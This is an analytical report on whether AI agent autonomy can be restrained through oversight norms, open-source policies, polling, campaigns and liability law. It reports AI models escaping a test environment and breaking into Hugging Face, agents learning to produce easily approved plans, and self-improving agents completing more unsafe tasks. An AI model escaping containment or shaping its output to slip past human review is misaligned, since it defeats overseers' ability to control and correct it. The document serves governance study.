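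These numbers are invented, but both problems are real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that having a human in the loop is often impractical, that human error can compound a system's errors, and that people tend to trust AI more than they should. Mitchell and Ghosh later argued with Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users approve requests without reading them and gradually lose practice at the underlying work. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve without careful review.

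The two papers are compatible, but the second makes the first harder to apply, because a company can no longer satisfy the norm just by pointing to an approval button. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, which would estimate *c* directly. They also suggest having users record their own view before they see the agent's, rotating reviewers, and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. They concede that users may dislike systems designed to curb over-reliance.

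Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. As users of the company's coding agent gained experience, they increasingly let it proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. This could be a better use of their attention than constant approvals, or it could mean that they miss problems that don't look unusual. We can't tell which from the interruption rate alone.

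The arithmetic above treats all errors as equally bad, but the argument against full autonomy is stronger when their severity is considered. An agent that can write new code and connect to other systems could make one error that does more harm than a thousand small ones, whereas an agent that can only read one folder cannot empty a bank account, however rarely it asks permission. Risk therefore depends heavily on which files, websites and systems an agent can affect. Developers can restrict these by sandboxing the agent.

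The most direct measurements concern agents that modify themselves. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found reports of declining safety whether agents changed their models, memories, tools or ways of working. The share of unsafe tasks that one agent, SEAgent, completed on a benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Safety can therefore erode while an agent improves itself, though these results don't show that it must. The survey leaves open whether an agent could preserve a safety property over many cycles with no human input.

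So full autonomy doesn't always mean more risk, but there is enough evidence to ask for it to be justified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes roughly this view. It accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends approval at set points that depend on how risky and reversible an action is. Developers could relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable, so autonomy would be "earned rather than granted by default". Adewumi and colleagues, by contrast, reject any time limit on their position because they think some of their arguments will always hold.

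Another objection is that the debate has moved on. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points to rapid progress and massive investment, and treats the main question as who controls agents' access to online services. Investment is a reason to think agents will be hard to stop, but not a reason to think they are safe. The paper also accepts that the dangers are real, and proposes agents that act within a delegated scope, carry authenticated credentials and owe duties to their users. These limits are more useful than the point about investment, since a developer could offer them as part of a justification.

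### A red line on self-improvement

Some researchers have tried to agree on a narrower prohibition. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, scientists from China and the West proposed several red lines for AI systems. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists some of the field's most respected researchers among the statement's signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

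IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* states that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". The rule also covers a system creating others at least as capable as itself. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. As a follow-up, Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes requiring developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the lines.

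The difficulty is that "approval" can mean very different things. If a developer's agents write the training code for a new model, run hundreds of small experiments and recommend a design, a manager might approve the project at the start and see nothing more until the end. She might read the agents' two-page summary before authorising the final training run. Or she might insist on understanding every important change. All three are explicit approvals, but only the last gives her much chance of noticing a problem. Requiring "assistance" as well adds little if typing in a password counts as assistance.

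Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear, but their recommendations imply a demanding standard. They recommend that developers understand every safety-relevant detail of how their systems are trained and tested, and not let AI systems assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

Developers have meanwhile moved closer to the red line. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that by 2026, AI models wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, and a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. Anthropic could reasonably say that it respects the red line because human engineers still take part, though an outside scientist could reasonably ask how closely anyone can read that much code. Anthropic has written that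 slowing the technology down would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it. The company therefore shares much of the scientists' concern, but they have not agreed on a test for what counts as approval.

### Open-source maintainers as enforcers

A norm on AI agents is easier to observe in open-source software, where volunteers and companies develop programs in public. Outsiders propose changes through "pull requests", and a project's maintainers decide whether to accept them. AI tools have made these requests very easy to produce, and many look plausible but waste the maintainers' time.

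*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, a September 2026 study by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, examines how projects have responded. The researchers searched the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and found 245 with rules on AI contributions. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, for a total of 281, and sorted them all by hand. When two of the researchers independently classified the same 30 policies, they agreed on 90% of the judgements.

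| Rule | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI-written comments and discussion | 27.8% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Explicitly bars autonomous agents | At most 9.3% |

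Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions, of which 26 (13.8%) were bans on autonomous agents. At most 26 of the 281 policies therefore contain such a ban. Their conclusion that agents such as OpenClaw "remain largely forbidden" is too strong if it refers to explicit bans. But two-thirds of the policies require a person to review, test or understand the contribution, which an unattended agent cannot satisfy. Only three policies accept low human involvement.

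Maintainers also enforce these rules, most often by closing a suspect pull request with little or no review, and next most often by banning the contributor. The terminal project Ghostty keeps a public list of people who submit bad AI work, which other projects can use too. Vitest, a testing tool project, puts the label "maybe automated" on requests that seem to come entirely from agents and closes them after three days unless a person responds. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running AI models, directly instruct agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets.

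This is the clearest working example of the norm that campaigners want, which is that AI help is acceptable if a person takes responsibility for it. However, maintainers adopted the rules mainly to protect their time and the quality of their code, so their motive will weaken if agents begin to submit excellent work. NetBox, a project for managing computer networks, has already replaced its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for coding agents. Other projects have become stricter, and Hora and colleagues report only this one reversal, but they expect more projects to move from prohibition to guidance as the tools improve.

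The rules also control only what enters a project, so a company can sell an unattended coding agent to thousands of private businesses without any maintainer's permission. The study contains no evidence that an agent developer has changed a product because of these policies.

### Would young researchers turn down the work?

Refusing a job is one of the few sanctions that could affect a company directly. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Almost all came from universities that taught some ethics as part of the degree. Respondents ranked six considerations in choosing a job, with 1 the most important. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet,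 Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

The survey asked about work that served the military, exploited workers, damaged the environment, invaded privacy or harmed mental health. Of the respondents, 30% were concerned or strongly concerned about military uses of their work, and 22% were strongly concerned about privacy. The researchers then looked for people who had applied to companies whose activities conflicted with their stated concerns, and showed them examples. Only 55% said this made them less likely to apply there. The share who actually changed their applications may well be smaller, since respondents were only stating an intention.

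Their explanations would worry anyone hoping to build a norm. Some were desperate for any job, and others wanted the salary or a famous name on their CV. Several argued that the company would hire someone else if they refused. The norm is weak for the same reason, since Larkfield can survive if one good engineer in ten ignores it.

A more hopeful finding is that students thought their peers cared less than they did. Although 22% were strongly concerned about privacy, they estimated that only 1% of the field felt the same way. People are less likely to speak up or refuse work if they expect to be alone, so publishing the real figures could be an easy way to strengthen a norm.

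The survey is a limited guide to AI companies. It was small, its respondents were volunteers, and it had no questions about autonomous agents. Frontier developers also compete for experienced researchers, who can turn down an offer far more easily than a new graduate can. But people who have spent years learning to build agents may be the least likely to object to them.

### Asilomar and NeurIPS

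Biologists have restrained their own research before. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape. Researchers broadly complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits.

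The following year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines that researchers had to follow to keep its funding. When the physician Martin Cline tested recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval, he lost federal grants. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over time, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. In effect, biologists had required laboratories to justify risky experiments, and then accepted evidence of safety as a justification.

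In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried a much weaker measure. It required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Authors could write that the requirement did not apply to their work, and the organisers told them that reviewers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of the statements and found that authors differed widely in how specific and certain they were about consequences. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from the whole conference and concluded that a rule requiring them needs better incentives and clearer guidance. By then NeurIPS had replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

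Asilomar changed which experiments scientists did and how they did them. The NeurIPS rule changed what authors disclosed, but there is little evidence that it changed which projects they chose. Writing the statement may have made some authors more careful in ways nobody recorded. Still, they could satisfy the rule with a few vague sentences, whereas biologists who ignored the guidelines could lose funding for their next experiment.

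### Who could enforce the norm on AI companies?

Asilomar worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments. Similarly, very few companies can afford to train the most capable AI models. But turning an existing model into an agent takes far fewer resources. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate a multi-step agent with a loop of two short instructions, in which the model's output determines whether the program takes another step. A norm among frontier developers might limit how they train models to act alone, but it would have much less effect on the many people who can build agents around existing models.

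AI companies also have no equivalent of the NIH. They depend on investors and customers, and can release a product without publishing a paper or applying for a grant. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg noted that most scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s were in public institutions and could speak freely, but that by 2008 many worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. Public funders could require human oversight in the AI research they support, but some of their money goes to groups such as LawZero that already favour caution.

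The hardest part of enforcing such a norm is detecting violations. A maintainer sees every pull request and can ask the sender to explain it. But if a company's AI agents design its next model while a manager approves summaries she barely reads, people outside see only the finished product. To learn how it was made, they would have to rely on the company's account or on employees willing to contradict it, who may risk dismissal.

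## Does the public want controllable AI, and can campaigns change its mind?

Members of the public see even less of a company's research than outside scientists do, but they can cancel subscriptions and vote. In repeated polls, large majorities of Americans have said they want AI to develop carefully and stay under human control. Most already wanted slower, more careful development before the main campaigns of 2026 began. Fewer than half say AI is very important to their vote, so campaigners probably have more to gain by making people care about AI than by changing their opinions of it.

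### What independent pollsters found

One of the best recent polls comes from the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. The centre uses a randomly selected panel, whereas many cheaper polls rely on volunteers. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

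The centre also asked how important various goals should be to the US government. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important. About as many rated protecting workers that highly, but only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

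A week earlier, from 16 to 18 September, CBS News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which is about as close as these polls come to asking about autonomy.

People are more positive about AI's effect on them personally than about its effect on society. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 57% said AI was bad for society but 50% said it was good for them personally.

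A company can't learn from any of these results what kind of system to build. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might be happy for Larkfield, the imaginary seller of an unattended office agent, to release the same agent two years later. Someone who wants human control might be satisfied with an emergency off-switch, which that agent already has, or might expect the agent to ask permission before every action. Larkfield could cite the same 8 in 10 as a reason to add a pause button or to cancel its next agent.

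### Sponsored polls and the choice of words

Campaign groups commission their own polls. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit that Aguirre runs, surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, shortly before publishing a set of principles for AI. The pollsters presented pairs of opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). FLI later announced that 83% agreed with the most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Voters preferred human control to speed by eight to one, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

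The 83% is very close to the AP-NORC result, so there is little sign that FLI's sponsorship inflated it. But the poll tested a principle that is easy to accept, because hardly anyone wants humanity to lose control of AI. FLI also concluded that voters reject an AI race "focused on human replacement", though many developers would dispute that description of the industry.

Other pollsters have made people choose between more concrete options. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) each cover a survey of about 1,000 registered voters. Politico asked about a pause, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports results from that poll.

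| Poll | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Humanity must remain in control of AI, or an opposing statement | 83% for control |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Regulation to protect the public interest, or to promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
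| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, at about the right pace, or too slowly | 64% too fast |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause development of more advanced models, or continue | 48% to 31% |

Support is lowest for the pause, the only option in the table that would make developers stop doing something. That fits the CBS finding that people want to slow AI down but not stop it. Still, these pollsters interviewed different people at different times, so wording may explain only part of the gap. Pollsters could test the effect of wording better by splitting one sample at random and giving each half a different question.

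Which age group seems more concerned about AI can depend on the question. In the May Fox News poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over called regulation urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. But in the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. A campaigner could therefore use these polls to argue for targeting either older or younger people.

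### What would people give up for control?

The Fox News question about China is a demanding test of support for caution, because President Trump gives competition with China as a reason not to slow down. Respondents still chose caution by four to one. But "careful" is an attractive word, and the question asked them to give up a national advantage rather than a personal one.

Developers would learn more if pollsters asked what people would give up for control. For example, pollsters could ask whether people would accept an assistant that takes an extra hour because it checks with them before spending money or sending emails, or whether they would pay more for it. Better still, a company could offer the assistant with and without these checks and count how many customers chose each version.

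So far, worry about AI does not seem to stop people from using it. In the December Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier, yet 48% used it at least monthly, up six points in six months. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press, is frustrated that the government doesn't regulate AI and deeply concerned about its effects on children, but she regularly uses it to create assignments.

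These figures cover AI of every kind, from search summaries to coding agents, so they don't show whether worried people hand over whole tasks. The study of Anthropic's coding agent is more direct evidence. Experienced users in that study increasingly let the agent proceed without approving each step, though programmers who choose to use an agent aren't typical of the public.

Voters also have many other concerns. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters about 16 issues before the midterm elections. AI came eleventh, with 44% calling it very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. That puts AI level with gun policy and abortion, which have motivated some American voters for decades, so 44% is not trivial. But respondents could call as many issues very important as they liked, so the poll doesn't show politicians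 which issues would change people's votes.

People have stronger views about data centres. In the same survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked such leaders. Campaigners might find many recruits among people angry about a local data centre. However, residents who want to protect their water supply or electricity bills could get everything they ask for without AI agents becoming easier to control.

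Americans also disagree about who should control AI. When Fox News asked in December who should oversee it, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. A company could try to satisfy the public with a voluntary commitment, because many people who want AI controlled don't expect politicians to do it.

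### Does autonomy itself worry people?

Polls about AI in general can't show whether people object to autonomy or to something else, such as losing their jobs. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tested autonomy directly, in four experiments with 2,702 people. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. All four concerned Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information.

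In the first experiment, 254 American adults each read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of Corion. In one, Corion could not turn itself on and never acted independently. In the other, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, abandoned its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. Readers rated the first Corion's autonomy at 12 out of 100 and the second's at 75.

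People who read about the autonomous Corion also saw AI in general as more harmful. The difference between the two groups' averages was 0.28 times the typical spread of answers (Cohen's *d* = 0.28). If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would see AI as more harmful about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The effect on support for banning advanced kinds of AI was 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Across all the experiments, Pauketat and colleagues again found that descriptions of autonomy made people feel more threatened by AI without changing their policy preferences. Campaigners can't assume that someone who finds autonomous agents unsettling will support restrictions.

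But the first experiment was a fairly weak test of what campaigners want to know. Its results are compatible with anything from a small fall in support for bans to a rise of 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, which would matter a great deal in politics. The questions covered bans on technologies such as AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI, and someone could oppose those bans but still want tight limits on office agents. Corion's independence was also charming rather than dangerous, and a story about an agent that emptied a customer's bank account might have produced a very different result.

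Readers of the autonomous description were also more likely to agree, for example, that AIs deserve respectful treatment (*d* = 0.44). An advert that portrays agents as independent minds could therefore create some sympathy for the agents, which campaigners may not want. In the second experiment, describing Corion as having feelings did increase support for bans (*d* = 0.30), but that effect was inconsistent across the later experiments.

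The public reacts more clearly to autonomy when lives are at stake. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents considered six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each group, the system either advised a human, acted with a human in the loop, or acted alone.

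Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. But respondents made little distinction among most of the other uses. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons may not mind an AI agent choosing which dataset to download, so campaigners should be careful about citing opposition to these weapons as evidence of opposition to autonomous agents in general.

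Jungherr and colleagues also expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but found that they were more supportive. They suggest that some respondents may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, warnings that AI is extremely powerful could persuade some people that their own country must have it first. The survey shows only that the two attitudes are correlated, and it didn't test whether warnings change people's minds.

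### What campaigners ask people to support

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists signatories as varied as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. By June 2026, FLI had counted 134,015 signatures.

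The prohibition proposed in the Statement would affect only companies trying to build superintelligence, so Larkfield could sign the Statement and go on selling its unattended office agent. Lifting the prohibition would depend partly on public opinion, which gives both sides a reason to keep commissioning polls.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 has much more to say about ordinary products. According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, it has 34 principles and backing from teachers' and actors' unions, faith groups, progressives and conservatives. The section on human control, which the campaign group Ekō reproduces on a petition site, contains demands that would cost companies very different amounts:

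| Demand | What a developer would have to change |
|---|---|
| Describe systems' capabilities and limitations honestly | What it discloses |
| Build in a way for operators to shut powerful systems down promptly | The product |
| Let people understand, guide and override AI systems | The product, perhaps drastically |
| Accept independent review before developing highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control | Its plans, if the reviewers object |
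| Build no system that can improve itself autonomously, copy itself or resist shutdown | Its research programme |
| Stop developing superintelligence until the Statement's two conditions hold | Its course |

A company could adopt the top two rows, announce its support for the Declaration's principles, and still continue its most dangerous research. Campaigners who want companies to change course will need to keep asking about the bottom rows.

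FLI's advertisements are simpler. Its "Protect What's Human" campaign, with a budget of up to $8 million, ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In *'Protect what's human'*, Combs describes two of the minute-long films. One asks whether the next generation will grow up with real friends, teachers and first dates, and warns that machines can't raise children. The other celebrates the hands that built America and ends with an appeal to regulate AI.

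Neither script, as Combs reports them, mentions agents or off-switches. Omitting them is a sensible way to reach parents and workers who have never thought about AI autonomy. But a viewer persuaded by the first film might press for age limits on chatbots, which a government could impose without regulating systems that act on their own.

Ekō's petition for the Declaration has the same mismatch between its message and its request. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) opens by claiming that every powerful technology in history has had an off-switch. Ballistic missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, are an obvious counterexample. Ekō also claims that companies are explicitly designing some powerful AI systems to resist being stopped, but doesn't name any. People who sign the petition ask for AI that serves humanity, accountable companies and protection for work and relationships. The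 text they sign doesn't mention an off-switch, so even a huge number of signatures would be poor evidence of support for one.

The number of signatures is unclear. Scripps News published *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) on 16 September, the day after campaigners gathered in Washington, but the target on Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration* page is only one million. Neither the headline nor the target is a verified count, so it is safest to conclude that the petition had not shown it had millions of supporters.

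Other groups want governments to act together. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* statement calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The video creators promoting it advertise more than 300 million subscribers in total. Humans in Control (2026), an American group that Vael Gates founded in January, wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. It also aims to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election, which addresses the weakness in the polls better than another effort to increase agreement would.

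### How would campaigners know that a message worked?

Campaigns can buy attention. Videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. But a view doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, remembered the argument a week later or wrote to a politician. Some viewers will have agreed already, and others will have watched because they like the creator.

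A randomised trial could separate these possibilities. Researchers would show an advert about controllable AI to some people and an unrelated one to others, then question both groups immediately to measure the effect and again after a month to see how much of it lasted. Pauketat and colleagues questioned people soon after they had read about Corion, so they did not measure what readers thought a month later.

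If about 80% of people already want human control, a successful advert can't raise that number much. Researchers would learn more from the trial by asking participants whether AI would affect their vote, or by giving them the chance to contact a representative or choose a product with more approval steps.

Even a valuable effect would be hard to detect. Suppose an advert increases the share of voters who call AI very important to their vote from 44% to 46%. Researchers would need about 9,700 people in each group being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard. The American polls described above typically interviewed between 1,000 and 2,150 people. A campaign could therefore change the views of hundreds of thousands of voters nationwide without ordinary polls detecting it.

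FLI ran its advertisements in states where it said AI was already affecting the economy. If opinion hardened more in Michigan than in Ohio, the cause might be the advertisements or whatever made FLI pick Michigan. FLI could have made the campaign a large experiment by choosing at random which towns saw the advertisements.

### Incidents, insiders and the trend in opinion

One way to judge the campaigns, though perhaps an unreliable one, is to compare polls from before and after they began. The earliest useful poll is the 2025 Axios Harris 100, in which 77% of respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) provides another from January 2026, just before the advertisements.

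| Date | What happened | What pollsters found |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | | 77% prefer slower development that gets AI right |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | |
| December 2025 | | About 80% prefer careful development |
| January 2026 | | About 60% say AI use is moving too fast |
| February and March 2026 | FLI's advertisements and the Declaration | |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face; AI company staff petition for a slowdown | |
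| September 2026 | More incidents come to light; executives call for a slowdown; campaigners meet in Washington | 64% say AI is developing too fast |

Public concern about the pace of AI may not have increased. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was only about four points higher in September than in January, and sampling error alone could easily produce that difference. The polls also differed in sample and wording. Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI, while AP-NORC asked adults about its development.

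If concern did rise, the campaigns were only one possible cause. AI companies also had security incidents, which gave anyone worried about losing control of AI far more vivid evidence than a 60-second film. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed incidents by the end of September.

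Also in July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, didn't sign, but said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. In September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publicly supported slowing down, days before FLI's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026).

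The October ABC poll is weak evidence that the incidents affected public opinion. 73% of people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other risk, compared with 65% for job losses. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, although campaigners have warned about it for years. But ABC's figures come from a single month, and people might have rated hacking the same a year earlier.

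The campaigns may also have changed how people understood the incidents. People who had heard about AI escaping human control might see the Hugging Face break-in as a warning, and others as an ordinary security lapse. Any change in opinion would then have required both the incident and the campaign, so it would make no sense to divide the credit between them. Surveying the same people before and after July, and recording who had seen the advertisements, could have tested this.

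### Could control become a partisan cause?

Campaigners have worked hard to recruit from both parties, because their cause could stall if voters came to associate it with only one. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as part of a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Republicans who trust him might start to see supporting off-switches as disloyal, even if they had wanted them before.

There is already a gap between the parties, but its size depends heavily on the question:

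| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% |
| AI is bad for society (The Pulse of NH) | 63% | 47% |
| AI is very important to my vote (Pew Research Center; supporters of each party's candidates) | 54% | 34% |
| Regulation should put the public interest before innovation (Fox News) | 83% | 77% |

Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated human control of AI a high priority in the AP-NORC poll, and CBS News also found that views on AI did not closely follow party lines. The AP-NORC poll took place more than a week after Trump's remarks, and a majority of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. His opposition may have reduced their concern, but these polls can't show by how much.

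Politicians have not divided neatly by party either. At the Pro-Human Assembly, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar called for a ban on AI systems too powerful for humans to control, while Chip Roy, a Republican who is also from Texas, talked about God, the dignity of work and technology as a tool. Bannon and Beck may also help by showing conservatives that they can reject Trump's position on AI without joining the left. That is a plausible reason to recruit them, but testing whether their support persuades anyone would require an experiment.

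Democrats and Republicans disagree most about some of the policies that campaigners want most. In the May Fox News poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. Team Human and Humans in Control both put international agreements at the centre of their plans. It would be much easier to win support for an off-switch from both parties, but an off-switch would do little to stop companies in different countries from racing to build superintelligence.

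## Can regulators be persuaded to require human control?

By December 2026, regulators had mostly asked developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which is much weaker than requiring human control. The European Union has passed a law requiring human oversight of AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, but has postponed that requirement until December 2027. The American elections of November 2026 made stronger laws more likely, although President Trump can still veto them.

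### Five legal routes to control

A legislature that wants controllable AI has several options that would have very different effects on Larkfield, the imaginary seller of an unattended office agent.

| Legal route | What Larkfield would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Let a person follow, correct and overrule the agent's work | The person may approve everything without reading it |
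| Shutdown | Include a working off-switch | Somebody has to notice the problem in time |
| Approval before development | Convince an agency that its next agent will be safe before training it | The agency needs experts whom Larkfield can pay more |
| Limits on computing power | Keep its models below a fixed size | Developers learn to do more with less computation |
| Heavier liability | Pay for more of the harm its agent causes | Courts act after the harm, and the company may be unable to pay |

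Oversight and shutdown rules make a company change its product. Approval requirements and limits on computing power can prevent it from building a system at all, so they are more likely to force it to change its plans. Liability leaves the decision to the company but makes the dangerous option more expensive.

Computing limits are the easiest to check, because inspectors can count calculations more reliably than they can judge how autonomous a system is. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. When he wrote in March 2025, nobody had used that much computation to train a model. Chips could help enforce the cap by requiring a new digital permit after a certain number of calculations, so that a regulator could switch a model off by withholding the permit. Regulators could also estimate a chip's location by timing its reply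 to a message. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away.

However, a fixed cap becomes less effective as software improves. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models improved at that rate, a level of performance that took 10²⁸ operations would take only 10²⁷ about two and a half years later. A cap also restricts size rather than autonomy, so a model well below it could still run unattended. Aguirre therefore wants to combine the cap with a liability scheme that depends directly on autonomy.

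### Larkfield under Aguirre's liability scheme

Aguirre describes the ordinary American liability rule as fault-based. If Larkfield's agent deletes a customer's accounts, the customer has to show that Larkfield did something wrong, such as skipping obvious tests. Aguirre would impose strict liability on systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, so the customer would only have to show that the agent caused the loss. American courts already apply strict liability to some very dangerous activities, such as transporting explosives, and to keeping wild animals.

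The liability would also be "joint and several". If Larkfield had licensed its model from another company, the customer could recover the whole loss from either company, and the two companies would have to settle their shares between themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to halt work that clearly endangered the public.

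A company could avoid strict liability through a "safe harbour" if its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or demonstrably controllable. A model would count as small if it used at most a tenth of the computing caps, and the developer would only need to supply credible estimates to show this. For the other exemptions, the developer would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and an agency or accredited auditor would have to accept it.

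Aguirre pairs the liability rules with tiers of regulation. Several versions of Larkfield's agent would fare as follows, assuming that none is small enough for the computing exemption:

| Version of the agent | Liability | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Flags suspicious invoices for a person to check | Ordinary | Possibly a safety case before sale, depending on the use |
| Does any office task unattended, but worse than an expert | Ordinary | Registration before training; safety case and independent audits before sale |
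| Does any office task unattended, as well as an expert | Strict | Approval of a safety plan before training; guaranteed limits on risk and a permanent kill-switch before sale |
| The same expert agent, with an approval step that customers can turn off | Strict | The same as for the unattended expert agent |
| The expert agent, using a model above the computing caps | None, because Larkfield couldn't legally build it | Prohibition until countries agree to lift the cap |

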